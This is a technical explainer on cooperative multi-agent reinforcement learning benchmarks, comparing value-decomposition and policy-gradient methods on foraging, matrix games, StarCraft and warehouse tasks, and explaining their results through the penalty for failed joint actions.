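Level-based foraging makes the need for joint action explicit. Agents move around a grid that contains food, and every agent and food item has a level. An agent next to an item can try to load it, and the attempt succeeds if the levels of all the agents trying at that moment add up to at least the item's level. A level-2 agent can load a level-2 item alone but needs a teammate's help to load a level-3 item. A designer can also set the levels so that every item requires all the agents.

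*Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2021) compared nine methods on 25 tasks, including seven foraging tasks. The methods were VDN, QMIX, independent Q-learning and six that learn policies directly. In the foraging tasks, a return of 1 means the team collected all the food.

| Foraging task | Independent Q-learning | VDN | QMIX | Independent policy gradient |
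|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 grid, 2 agents, both needed for every item | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 10 × 10 grid, 3 agents, 3 items | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| 15 × 15 grid, 4 agents, 3 items | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.99 |
| 15 × 15 grid, 3 agents, 5 items | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.89 |

VDN and QMIX did best in the task where every item needed both agents. A failed attempt to load carries no penalty in that task, so trying is never worse than waiting, however unreliable the partner is. On the large grids they did badly, even though not every item needed the whole team. Independent Q-learning also did badly there, so value decomposition can't be the main cause. Agents that start by moving at random rarely reach food on a large grid. The policy-gradient methods also trained for 20 million steps, compared with 2 million for the Q-learning methods. Papoudakis and colleagues allowed the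 extra steps because methods without a replay buffer use each step only once, but the difference makes the two groups harder to compare.

The benchmark also included Claus and Boutilier's climbing and penalty games, which the agents played for 25 rounds per episode. In the penalty game, all nine methods earned the maximum of 250 when the penalty was zero. When it was 25 or more, all nine earned about 50, or 2 per round, from the safe joint action. This is consistent with the safe action having the higher average payoff once the penalty exceeds 8. In the climbing game, VDN and QMIX earned an average of 175 out of a possible 275, or 7 per round. Individual runs varied a lot.

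In StarCraft, by contrast, VDN and QMIX had two of the highest returns in the mixed infantry battle. Independent Q-learning had the highest of all nine methods with three Stalkers against five Zealots, so agents in that battle can do well without any special way of learning together. (Returns are not the same as wins. Shields recover, and Tao and colleagues point out that under the usual reward a team might gain by letting enemies recover and then damaging them again.)

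### When failed loading has a cost

*Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht, 2022) added a penalty to the foraging game. Loading the food gave a reward of 1, and each failed attempt gave a penalty of 0.6. In the two-agent version, both agents had to load the food at the same time.

The outcome changed, and VDN, QMIX, QTRAN, QPLEX and MAPPO all failed to get returns significantly above zero. A team that never tries to load also gets a return of zero. The paper gives these results only as curves.

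The threshold from the predator game explains why. With a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.6, an agent beside the food does better by trying only if its partner also tries with a probability above

0.6 / (1 + 2 × 0.6) = 3/11, or about 27%.

A partner that picks one of five actions at random tries to load the food 20% of the time. Loading therefore looks like the worse choice from the start, even for two agents already at the food, and it looks even worse as exploration declines.

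Christianos and colleagues' own method, Pareto actor-critic, leaves the partner's current behaviour out of this calculation. It learns a value for every joint action, and when it updates an agent's policy, it assumes that the others will choose whatever suits that agent's action best. In the three-action table with payoffs of 8, −12 and 0, A is then worth 8, and B and C are worth 0, no matter how often the partner plays A. The assumption is reasonable when all agents agree on the best outcome, because the partner then also benefits from making the assumed choice.

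Distributed Q-learning is optimistic in a similar way, but lucky rewards can make it overestimate an action. Pareto actor-critic averages the rewards of each joint action before taking the maximum, so a single lucky reward should do less harm. Taking the maximum still inflates the value estimates. With one-step targets, the estimates were far higher than the rewards the agents received, and the agents learned poorly. Targets that included several steps of actual rewards fixed this.

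With two agents, only Pareto actor-critic and a variant of it learned to collect the food. With three agents, and food that sometimes needed all of them, Pareto actor-critic came close to the maximum of 1. The variant, which estimates joint values with a coordination graph, reached only about 0.6, as did MAPPO. Christianos and colleagues think neither could collect food that needed three agents. The graph only represents payoffs for pairs of agents, and the variant also failed to find the best joint action in a three-agent climbing game.

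QPLEX chose the best joint actions in the two-agent climbing and penalty games but failed at foraging with a penalty. Its ability to represent the payoffs was enough in the single-step games but not in the longer foraging task. MAPPO found a best joint action in the penalty game, even with a penalty of 100, but not in the climbing game. Independent Q-learners had shown the same pattern in earlier work by Matignon and colleagues.

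In Boulder Push, two agents must push a boulder to the edge of an 8 × 8 grid. Each joint push earns 0.1, pushing alone is penalized by 0.1, and finishing earns 1. VDN and QMIX partly succeeded, though they failed to coordinate at some steps. If an agent's partner picks one of four directions at random, it pushes the right way a quarter of the time, so pushing is worthwhile if success earns more than 0.2. An ordinary push earns less than that, but the final push earns 1.1. Once the agents have finished a few times, that larger reward also raises the value of earlier pushes.

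Pareto actor-critic did better than both, but it had negative returns for the first half of training because its agents kept trying to push despite the penalties. The number of joint actions it must evaluate also grows exponentially with the number of agents, so Christianos and colleagues could run only the graph-based variant on StarCraft, with teams of seven and nine. They note that other methods can solve those battles too, because the battles don't combine high risk with high reward.

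### Features that predict success

Team size doesn't reliably predict whether these methods succeed. Tuned QMIX won every StarCraft game with 27 Marines but failed at a foraging task with two agents and one item of food. The need for several agents to act together doesn't reliably predict failure either, since VDN collected all the food when every item needed two agents and failed attempts carried no penalty.

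How much an agent loses by trying alone, relative to the reward for success, is more informative. VDN and QMIX do well if a partner that is still exploring joins in often enough to make trying worthwhile on average. In StarCraft, a lone attack usually earns enough reward to be worthwhile by itself. In foraging without a penalty, an agent loses nothing by trying alone. With a penalty of 0.6, partners acting at random join in too rarely to make trying worthwhile, and both methods fail.

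Random play must also reach the reward often enough for the agents to learn from it. It rarely does in Papoudakis and colleagues' warehouse tasks, where robots earn a reward only after finding a requested shelf and delivering it, which takes a long series of correct moves. Each robot can do this alone, and there is no penalty for failing, but VDN and QMIX still earned less than 1 in all three warehouses. MAPPO earned between 21 and 49 with ten times as many training steps. Independent Q-learning did no better than VDN and QMIX, whereas an independent version of PPO earned between 20 and 32. This kind of failure calls for better exploration or more frequent rewards, and a more flexible mixing network probably wouldn't help.
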